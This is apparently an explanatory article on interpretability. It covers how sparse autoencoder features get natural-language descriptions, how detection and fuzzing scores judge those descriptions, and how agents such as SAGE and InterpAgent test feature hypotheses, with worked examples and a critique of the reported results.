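# Using language-model agents to interpret sparse autoencoder features and test hypotheses about a model's behaviour

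## What are sparse autoencoder features, and how do they get their descriptions?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts, called features, drawn from a set of many thousands or sometimes millions. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, legal terms, or apostrophes. This makes them useful in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, because the raw numbers inside a model are unlabeled.

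Features have no labels after training. Someone has to look at the texts on which a feature is active and write down what those texts have in common. People cannot do this by hand for millions of features, so a second language model usually writes the descriptions. In newer work, the second model is an agent, which repeatedly chooses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. An agent can run experiments on a single feature to find out what it means. It can also search through many features to check a suspicion about the model under investigation (the target model), for instance that the target model gives lower ratings to job applications from women.

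### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small open model in which each list has 512 numbers. A model's later layers compute only from these activations, so the activations contain any information the model has extracted from the text so far.

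Most entries in the list, or neurons, stand for more than one thing, so the list is hard to interpret entry by entry. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Someone who learns that it is active on a token learns very little about that token.

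The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations (a particular mixture of neurons) instead of its own neuron. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more if they can overlap slightly. Slight overlap does little harm as long as only a few directions are in use on any one token, and most concepts, such as the Korean language or the Golden Gate Bridge, are absent from most text.

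Neurons can also become polysemantic without any overlap between directions, because responding to more than one kind of text can give a lower loss. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one on/off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next token perfectly after A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training favours the lower loss and therefore the polysemantic neuron. The group tried several times to train models with monosemantic neurons, then gave up and decomposed the activations of an ordinary model instead. In their main experiment, an SAE decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 features.

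### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time the medium-sized production model of the AI company Anthropic. Their SAE has two halves. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is active:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of $D$ activations for one token at one layer, and $i$ numbers the features from 1 to $F$, where $F$ is much larger than $D$. In training, the SAE learns a list of $D$ weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and a number $b_i$, the bias, for each feature. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that token, and it is zero for nearly all features.

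The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a list of $D$ numbers that the SAE also learns. The SAE adds the same vector $\mathbf{b}$ every time, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction.

Training adjusts all these numbers so as to make the following loss small:

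$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means the average over the training activations, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by $\lambda$, a number the researchers choose. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a high $\lambda$ makes the SAE use few features and lose information, while a low one improves reconstruction but activates so many features that they become hard to interpret. The factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ stops training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, which would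 leave the reconstruction unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at one, and they also use the same weights for the encoder and the decoder.

A small example has two activations and three features, whose directions have length one and point 120 degrees apart: $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2 = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ and $\mathbf{d}_3 = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. The encoder uses the same vectors as its weights, and all biases are zero. On a token where only concept 1 is present, with strength 2, the activations are $(2, 0)$. The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns exactly $(2, 0)$. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present with strength 2, the activations are $(1, \sqrt{3})$, the feature strengths after ReLU are 1, 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is half the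 correct size. Two activations can therefore represent three features if the features seldom occur together, and an SAE relies on the same assumption at a much larger scale.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so the features may fail to capture up to 35 percent of it. About 2 percent of the features in the smallest SAE and 65 percent in the largest were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

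Few people outside an AI company can train an SAE on its production models, so most work on features uses open models with ready-made SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These SAEs replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold.

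### From a trained feature to a written description

Using one language model to describe the parts of another began with neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. For each neuron, GPT-4 received texts with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation. Then, given only the explanation, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which later authors call the simulation score.

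In a summary under the same title, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations for the 307,200 neurons scored poorly. A little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Neurons are so often polysemantic that a poor explanation could be due to the neuron as much as to GPT-4. Cunningham and colleagues ran the same test on SAE features and found that they scored well above neurons in the model's early layers, though the advantage almost disappeared by the last layer. Scores also varied widely between features. Among the first five in one of their SAEs, they ranged from −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object" to 0.57 for "the number '5'", with some activity on names and nouns.

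The remaining problem was doing this cheaply enough for millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) introduced the pipeline that most later work uses or takes as a baseline, available as a library called Delphi. The pipeline is easiest to follow through one of the paper's example features.

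The first step is to find where the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues ran the target model over a sample of 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256, and recorded the strength of every feature on every token. Pieces of text on which a feature is active are its activating examples. For this feature, they include "will return to about its", "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The pipeline picks 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, marks the active tokens and lists their strengths. A language model, here Llama 3.1 70B, receives these examples with an instruction to summarise the pattern briefly. It wrote that the feature responds to prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with the sense of a return or reversal. That sentence goes into a database as the feature's description. Descriptions of this kind are called one-shot because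 the model writes them in a single pass from the examples, without running any experiments. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a million of them cost about 200 dollars.

A feature's description depends on which examples the explaining model is given. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature is most active on mentions of the bridge and weakly active on other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments, so a model given only the strongest examples will write a narrower description than one given the whole range. Either choice can produce a poor description. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues got "the concept of a buffer" from the strongest examples, while examples from the whole range showed that the feature also responds to "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television series. The wider description predicted the feature's activity much better. For another feature, the strongest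 examples produced a clear description (food, often leftovers), while the wider sample produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that predicted activity hardly better than chance. Some features provide almost no examples to describe. In a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent of features were never active in the 10 million tokens.

Most people read these descriptions on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform. A feature's page there typically has the description at the top, then the strongest activating examples, the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. For example, the feature described as "documentation links and related topics" is active on 0.006 percent of tokens and makes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation" more likely as the next word. Some newer descriptions are also based on these output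 tokens. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method, for instance, gives the describing model 24 tokens around each strong activation and the ten output tokens that the feature makes most likely. Readers can vote on a description or add their own. They can also search more than 50 million entries, either by the meaning of the description or by entering a text to see which features it activates. Programs can run the same searches through an API, which makes the site useful to agents.

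### How detection and fuzzing score a description

A description that sounds sensible may still be wrong, so the pipeline scores each one. Paulo and colleagues judge a description by how well it lets a reader tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. They define several scores on this basis, and later studies mostly use two of them.

For the detection score, a language model (the scorer) receives the feature's description and a shuffled set of texts, only some of which activate the feature. It has to pick out those that do. The score is the share of texts it classifies correctly.

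The fuzzing score applies the same test to individual tokens. Each text has one or more tokens highlighted, and the scorer has to identify the texts in which the feature is active on the highlighted tokens.

An example feature from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, shows how the two differ. It is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The ten sentences below are invented.

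| | Sentence | Feature active? | Word highlighted for fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Please don't stop the music. | yes | stop |
| 2 | The rain won't stop before noon. | yes | stop |
| 3 | Don't stop at the first answer. | yes | stop |
| 4 | My neighbour's dog won't stop barking. | yes | stop |
| 5 | We don't stop for lunch on Fridays. | yes | stop |
| 6 | The bus stop is on the left. | no | left |
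| 7 | They had to stop and rest. | no | rest |
| 8 | Her train leaves at nine. | no | train |
| 9 | He doesn't eat fish. | no | fish |
| 10 | The soup needs more salt. | no | soup |

Suppose the scorer applies each description literally and without error. Three candidate descriptions would then score as follows.

| Description | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
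| the word "stop" after "don't" | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. In detection, the scorer picks sentences 1 to 7 and is wrong about the bus stop and the people who had to rest. It makes no mistakes in fuzzing, where it only has to recognise that "left" and "rest" are not the word "stop". The description with "don't" alone is too narrow and misses sentences 2 and 4 in both tests. As the broad description shows, a description that gets the word right but the context wrong can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Paulo and colleagues found real cases of this, including a description of a class of verbs that scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The example also depends on including sentences 6 and 7. If the five inactive sentences had been drawn at random from a large corpus,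 probably none would have contained "stop", and the broad description would have scored perfectly on both tests.

In practice the sets are larger. EleutherAI's first version of the detection test used 50 activating texts, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 20 non-activating texts. Because the sets were unequal, a scorer could do well by always answering yes, so EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two sets. Versions of fuzzing differ in where the wrong highlights go. The table follows Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, which highlights random tokens in texts where the feature is inactive, while EleutherAI's first version highlighted the wrong tokens in activating texts.

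Chance is 0.5 on either test, and Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.51 when they assigned descriptions to features at random. Real descriptions of features in Gemma 2 9B had medians of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A typical one-shot description is therefore informative about its feature, but a scorer using it still misclassifies about one text in four. With Llama 70B as the scorer, scoring 100,000 features cost an estimated $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation. When people rated the descriptions, their ratings agreed best with the fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). It is harder to establish whether a higher score means a better description, and studies of agents depend on the answer.

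### Steering and ablation

Detection and fuzzing both concern the texts that activate a feature, but they don't test how the feature affects the model's output. To find that out, researchers have to change the model's activations while it runs and see how the output changes. Steering adds the feature's direction to the activations, or strengthens it where it is already present, while ablation removes the feature's contribution.

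In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) illustrate steering with a feature for cats. They raise the feature's strength in the SAE, use the decoder to rebuild the activations, and replace the model's original activations with the result. Cunningham and colleagues ablated (removed) a feature that is active almost only on apostrophes. This lowered the predicted score for "s" as the next token more than for any other token, as expected if the model uses the feature to complete words such as "let's".

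In that case, the feature's effect on the output matches the texts that activate it, but this isn't always so. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. A description that fits the activating texts may also fail to predict anything about the output. Within months of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested its explanations and found that even GPT-4's most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal efficacy.

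### What an agent adds

The writer of a one-shot description has only the examples the corpus happened to supply. If all 40 contain both "don't" and "stop", the writer cannot tell which word matters. People who work with features by hand can test sentences of their own. Neuronpedia has let them do this since its early days because, as *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains, the strongest examples can mislead. An agent can run such tests without a person. It writes a text, measures the feature's strength on it, and uses the result to decide what to test next. If it has the tools, it can also steer and ablate the feature. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations improved when it proposed counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the activations, and hoped for models that would form, test and revise hypotheses as a human researcher does.

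Agents of this sort do two rather different jobs.

One use of agents is to work out what a single feature means and improve its description in a database such as Neuronpedia. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. According to Neuronpedia's one-shot description, the feature responds to English negative contractions with "n't". The agent found that the feature stayed at zero on "won't" and "don't" but was active on "can't", so its final description covered only the ending of "can't".

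The agent's other job is to judge a claim about how the target model behaves, using features, often many of them, as evidence. Suppose a firm uses a model to rank job applications, and an auditor suspects that the model ranks women lower. An agent could search the stored descriptions for features related to women, first names and pronouns, and check which of them are active while the model processes the applications. It could change only the name on one application, from "Daniel" to "Danielle" (a counterfactual edit), and see whether the rank drops. Then it could ablate the features it found and see whether the difference in rank disappears.

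The quality of feature descriptions affects an agent's verdict on a hypothesis, because a bad description can hide a relevant feature from the agent's search. EleutherAI ran its pipeline on the features behind a classifier that works from people's biographies, a standard test case for gender bias. One feature was active on function words and punctuation, and Llama could not work out from the examples what the feature represented. Its connection to gender was clear only from the list of output tokens it promotes: "her", "she", "herself". An agent searching for gender among descriptions written only from activating examples would have missed this feature.

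Even a correct description of a feature doesn't show that the feature affects the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found features for bias, lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading much into this, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A model that reads applications from women will very likely have active features that respond to women, whether or not it treats them unfairly. The agent in the hiring case could describe all of those features correctly and still be wrong about the model if none of them affects the ranking.

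## How does an agent test what makes a feature activate?

An agent tests a description by deriving predictions from it. If a feature responds to English contractions with "n't", it should be active on "She won't come" and inactive on "She will not come".

An agent can test a feature's description by writing positive texts, which fit the description and should activate the feature, and negative texts, which don't fit and shouldn't activate it. If several positive texts leave the feature at zero, the description is too broad or wrong. If a negative text activates the feature, the description is too narrow. The agent needs both kinds of text. Suppose a feature responds to every "n't" contraction, but its description mentions only "can't". All the positive texts will contain "can't" and activate the feature, so an agent that writes only positive texts will never discover the mistake.

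Negative texts are only informative if they come close to fitting the description. "The soup needs more salt" would leave a contraction feature at zero whether its description was good or bad. A contrasting pair, such as "I can't hear you" and "I won't hear you", is often the best test because the texts differ in one element, so any difference in activation must come from that element.

Agents first ran such tests on vision models. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) describes MAIA, which creates and edits images to find out what a part of a vision model responds to. SAGE and InterpAgent apply the same idea to language model features.

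### SAGE's testing loop

Han and colleagues released SAGE in November 2025. Like a one-shot description, it starts from the ten texts on Neuronpedia that activate the feature most strongly. GPT-5 reads them and writes several competing explanations. The prompt requires claims specific enough to test ("English -tion suffixes", not "English words"), and at least one must be about texts that should not activate the feature.

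SAGE then tests each explanation in its own cycle. GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, the target model processes the text, SAGE records the activation, and GPT-5 compares it with the prediction. GPT-5 accepts the explanation if the activation is strong and rejects it if repeated tests produce nothing. After a partial match, it refines the explanation and tests the new version. The fourth outcome, "refute", applies when a result flatly contradicts the prediction, but despite the name, GPT-5 keeps the explanation for the time being and writes a different text to find out why. GPT-5 chooses between the four outcomes by reading the activations, not by applying a numerical rule.

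GPT-5 consults a record of all the results when it writes the next test. The cycles end when GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every explanation, or after a maximum number of turns. GPT-5 then reviews the evidence, up to three times, and can ask for more tests. The sample tests in the review prompt seem to concern a feature for lengths of time. One is "Batteries last for hours", and the negative ones are "She left for Paris" and "I bought it for $5", which keep the word "for" but change what follows it. Finally, GPT-5 combines the accepted explanations into one description. If several don't overlap, the description lists them as separate meanings of a polysemantic feature.

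SAGE's tests corrected an overly broad one-shot description of the "can't" feature in Qwen3-4B. The description, negative contractions with "n't", failed in the second test, on a sentence with "won't", and again in the tenth, on "don't". The feature stayed active on the ending of "can't" when the spelling, punctuation or line breaks changed. The one-shot writer presumably saw many examples with "can't" and made a sensible guess that the pattern extended to other negative contractions.

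In other cases the tests mostly confirm the one-shot description. Neuronpedia described one feature in Gemma 2 2B as multithreading synchronization, especially locks (which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once). SAGE confirmed that the feature was active on such code in Python, C++ and Java. It then tried "He turned the lock on the door", "unlock" and "Sherlock", all of which left the feature at its baseline. The new description includes this limit, but few readers of the old one would have expected the feature to respond to door locks.

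Some boundaries would be very hard to guess from examples. SAGE's description of another Qwen3-4B feature has two parts. The first is "amnesty" in lower case, excluding Amnesty International. The second is a group of words that includes "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but excludes "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" and "hamster". The near misses establish that the second group has no common meaning, only a similar sequence of letters.

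### Why one score rose much more than the other

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B. The Qwen features come from a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce a layer's computation instead of its activations. They took ten random features from each of layers 3, 7, 11 and 23 in each model, for a total of 120. GPT-5 filled every role in SAGE and also wrote the one-shot Neuronpedia descriptions used for comparison, so any difference should come from the procedure rather than the model writing the descriptions.

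Their first measure, generative accuracy, resembles the loop itself. A language model reads only the description and writes $N$ sentences that should activate the feature. The score is the share that succeed:

$$\text{generative accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[a(s_k) > \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\max}\right]$$

Here $a(s_k)$ is the feature's highest activation on any token of sentence $k$, and $a_{\max}$ is its highest activation in the ten original examples. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

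The second measure, predictive accuracy, is essentially the simulation score that OpenAI introduced for neurons. The test texts come from groups with high, medium and low activation, and none were used to write the description.

The table gives averages over the four layers, calculated from the published figures.

| Target model | Generative, one-shot | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one-shot | Predictive, SAGE |
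|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Generative accuracy almost doubled, while predictive accuracy rose by 0.07. The reason may be that an overly broad description lowers generative accuracy more, as with the "can't" feature. Suppose a model writes ten sentences from the description "negative contractions with n't", and two contain "can't" while the rest contain "don't", "won't" or "isn't". Generative accuracy is 0.2, but with the description "can't" it would be 1. Predictive accuracy hardly differs between the two descriptions, because the texts that activate this feature contain "can't", and the broad description correctly predicts activity on its ending. It causes errors only where another negative contraction appears in the same text.

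*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a broad description failing in this way. Neuronpedia describes one feature in Gemma 2 9B as coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions. A model given this description wrote a sentence about HTML buttons, and the feature's activation was zero. A more specific description mentioned the programming language Dart, and a sentence written from it reached an activation of 135.54. The same study, which shares an author with SAGE, measured the generative accuracy of one-shot descriptions on larger models. Neuronpedia's default descriptions scored between 16 and 38 percent, depending on the model and layer, and those written by GPT-5 scored between 19 and 54 percent. Low generative accuracy is therefore common among one-shot descriptions, and using a stronger model to write them only partly corrects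 it.

SAGE's large gain in generative accuracy comes partly from the measure's similarity to SAGE's own test. GPT-5 accepts an explanation when a text written from it activates the feature, and generative accuracy measures whether new texts written from the explanation also activate it. The measure also doesn't penalise descriptions that are too narrow. If a feature responded to all contractions, the description "can't" would still get full marks. Predictive accuracy does penalise this to some extent, since a narrow description misses the feature's activity in other texts. SAGE's predictive accuracy rose slightly, so its gain in generative accuracy probably didn't come from making descriptions too narrow in general.

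A sentence can also fail to activate a feature because of the feature itself rather than its description. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a test in which a language model writes new texts similar to a feature's activating examples, without being given a description. Some features that look interpretable from their examples stay inactive on many of the new texts. Even an accurate description could not give such a feature a generative accuracy of 1. In preliminary experiments, adding an automatically written description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which is consistent with the low scores of one-shot descriptions.

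Each of the twelve combinations of model and layer includes only ten features, so one feature going from complete failure to complete success raises its average by 0.1. Han and colleagues give no error bars. Their largest reported gain, 458 percent, is a rise from 0.12 to 0.67 in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B. The overall improvement is probably real, because generative accuracy rose in all twelve combinations. If SAGE's descriptions were no better than the others, this would happen about once in 4,096 tries. Predictive accuracy rose in eleven combinations and stayed at 0.65 in the other.

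The data don't support finer conclusions. Han and colleagues write that SAGE helps most in deeper layers, but the average gains in generative accuracy for layers 3, 7, 11 and 23 are 0.29, 0.33, 0.18 and 0.34, which show no clear trend. Layer 23 is also the last layer of GPT-OSS-20B, while Qwen3-4B has another dozen after it. It is also unclear how many starting explanations SAGE needs. Han and colleagues describe a set-up with four, but recommend ten as the default based on a separate experiment, in which predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen.

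The samples are small partly because testing each feature uses many tokens. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that SAGE used about 800,000 tokens per feature. Their own agent scored 91 percent, compared with SAGE's 78 percent, on a test that includes near-miss negative texts.

### InterpAgent's loop

SAGE's prompts encourage GPT-5 to run negative tests but let it decide how many. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system built for Google's Gemma 2 models, in which half the texts in each test are negative. One part of InterpAgent searches for relevant features. The other, FeatureExplainer, starts from one or more hypotheses about a feature and writes 24 texts for each: 12 that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It measures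 the feature's activation on all of them and scores the hypothesis on seven metrics.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Detection | how well a language model, given the hypothesis, separates activating texts from the others |
| Fuzzing | how often a language model agrees that highlighted words fit the hypothesis |
| Surprisal | how much better the activating texts fit the hypothesis than the controls do, in a language model's ratings |
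| Embedding similarity | the same comparison, made by a small model that measures closeness in meaning |
| Judge | how well the hypothesis captures the feature's strongest examples, in a language model's rating |
| p-value | how easily chance could produce the difference in activation between positive and control texts |
| Cohen's d | the size of that difference |

Only the last two use the measured strengths directly. Cohen's d is the difference between the two average activations, divided by their typical spread:

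$$d = \frac{\bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

A value of 0 means the positive texts activated the feature no more than the controls did, and a value above 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

InterpAgent ranks the competing hypotheses on each of seven metrics and averages the ranks, so the best possible average is 1. It then uses the weakest metrics to decide what to revise. Poor detection suggests that a hypothesis is too broad, and poor fuzzing suggests that it picks out the wrong words. The agent writes a revised hypothesis, which must differ from the earlier ones, and tests it in the same way. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, or sooner if the same hypothesis stays on top, its average rank has almost stopped improving, and new controls reveal no further counterexamples.

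If two hypotheses with different meanings both score well and each beats the other on at least one metric, InterpAgent flags the feature as polysemantic and reports both hypotheses. With GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, the whole process took 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature. Each feature cost 0.6 cents, roughly 30 times as much as a one-shot description.

### French phrasing, and code or science

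One published case study examines a feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B. The one-shot description was expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting, and it did not mention that the texts were in French. InterpAgent identified the language as French in its first revision and kept that detail in all later ones. The table shows its five hypotheses in shortened form.

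| Hypothesis | Cohen's d | Fuzzing | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 2: informal French, particularly about technology, troubleshooting and online communication | 2.53 | 0.75 | 1.92 |
| Revision 1: colloquial French in informal discussions of technology and troubleshooting | 2.24 | 0.00 | 2.28 |
| Revision 4: informal French in technology-related discussions | 1.39 | 0.00 | 3.21 |
| Revision 3: informal French in technology-related discussions and troubleshooting | −0.72 | 0.00 | 3.50 |
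| One-shot: knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.07 |

The texts that InterpAgent wrote from the one-shot description activated the feature no more than their controls did. The texts it wrote from the first two revisions activated the feature far more. The one-shot description had left out French, which clearly affects the feature's activation.

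The ranking of the revisions is much less convincing. All four mean nearly the same thing, but their values of d range from 2.53 to −0.72, and a negative d means that the controls activated the feature more than the positive texts did. Such small differences in wording are unlikely to explain this range. It probably depends on which texts the agent happened to write, and two dozen texts are too few to average out that variation.

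Without the fuzzing score, the top two tie at an average rank of 2.08. According to the appendix, InterpAgent computes this score by highlighting one or two random words in up to five activating texts and counting how often a language model agrees that they are responsible for the activation. A random word usually isn't responsible, so it is unclear why more agreement should indicate a better hypothesis.

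All four revisions also keep the topic of technology from the one-shot description. An agent could test whether the topic belongs there by comparing two informal French sentences, such as one about a broken printer and one about a broken chair. If both activated the feature equally, the agent could shorten the description to informal French.

In another case, InterpAgent compared six hypotheses about a feature in a later layer and found no clear winner. The hypotheses were one from its search component, a one-shot description and four revisions. The search component's hypothesis, "Coding snippets and equations", came first with an average rank of 2.29, and the one-shot description, "Terms related to medical research and methodologies", came second with 2.57. The revisions tried combinations such as pharmacology and geometry terms in compound or hyphenated form, and all four ranked below both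 starting hypotheses. InterpAgent flagged the feature as polysemantic because both starting hypotheses scored well but described different things, code and scientific prose.

The first hypothesis has a much larger lead on measured activations than on average rank. Its d is 13.07, against 0.99 for medical research, where the difference between positive texts and controls could be due to chance (p = 0.064). Averaging ranks hides this gap because a large lead on one metric counts the same as a small one. Medical research ranks second mainly because of the metrics on which a language model judges how well the texts match the hypothesis. The flag could therefore be right, or the feature could respond to something that code, equations and hyphenated terms have in common, which none of the six hypotheses describes.

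### Do the revisions beat the one-shot description?

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had each of three language models write a one-shot description of a feature, revise it up to four times and rank all the versions on the seven metrics. A revision ranked first for about 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. They conclude that refinement consistently outperforms the one-shot description.

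These percentages are less impressive than they look because there were four revisions and only one baseline. The appendix shows how often each of the five candidates came first.

| Model and layer | Features | Baseline | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
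| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

If the ranking were random, the baseline description would win 20 percent of the time and one of its four revisions would win 80 percent of the time. The results for Claude and Gemini do not differ meaningfully from chance, given the sample sizes. The baseline won for 10 of 60 features with Claude (12 expected by chance) and 62 of 300 with Gemini (60 expected). With GPT-4o mini, the baseline won for about 620 of 1,600 features, almost twice the 320 expected, so this model's revisions tended to be worse than the baseline.

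The chance level of 80 percent assumes that the five candidates are equally good and equally different from one another. The revisions may resemble each other more than they resemble the baseline, as they do in the French case, and then they tend to win or lose together. If all four revisions were identical and had identical scores, chance would be 50 percent. Chance would also be below 80 percent for features where the loop stopped early, although the fourth revision wins often enough that most runs must have reached it. Claude's and Gemini's revisions may therefore be real improvements, but the win rates don't establish that. However, GPT-4o mini's revisions did clearly worse against its own baseline than the other two models' revisions did against theirs, which supports Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's view that the method depends on the quality of the model running it.

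A fairer test would compare the baseline with only the final revision, on newly written texts, so that each would have a 50 percent chance of winning if they were equally good. SAGE's evaluation takes this form, comparing one final description with one baseline for each feature. Its results on 120 features are therefore better evidence that experiments improve descriptions than InterpAgent's results on nearly 2,000.

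## How does an agent find out what a feature does to the model's output?

SAGE and InterpAgent judge a description by measuring which texts activate the feature. None of their tests changes the feature to see what the model writes next, so they can miss its effect on the output. Liu and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "cat" and "kitten" but makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely when strengthened. An agent that only wrote texts about cats would confirm the description "cats" without discovering this effect.

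### Why triggers and effects differ

A feature's encoder weights determine what activates it, but it affects the output through its decoder direction, which later layers use to predict the next token. The token after "cat" is rarely "cat" again, so a feature that detects a word is useful to the model mainly for what the word implies about the text that follows.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes the effects of strengthening two features from Google's Gemma 2 models. The first, in an early layer, is active on the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately while the model continued "She saw" had no visible effect. Strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The second feature, in a late layer, makes the model more likely to write "hair". At the right strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about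 a girl whose hair was a mess, and at a higher strength it wrote "hair" over and over.

Arad and colleagues call the first kind an input feature and the second an output feature. They sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and found that few features are both. Input features are common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. Features in the layers between tend to score low on both measures.

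### Descriptions based on the output

To describe a feature's effects, an agent needs evidence about the model's output. The last step of the model's computation gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely to come next. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to find the tokens whose logits a feature raises.

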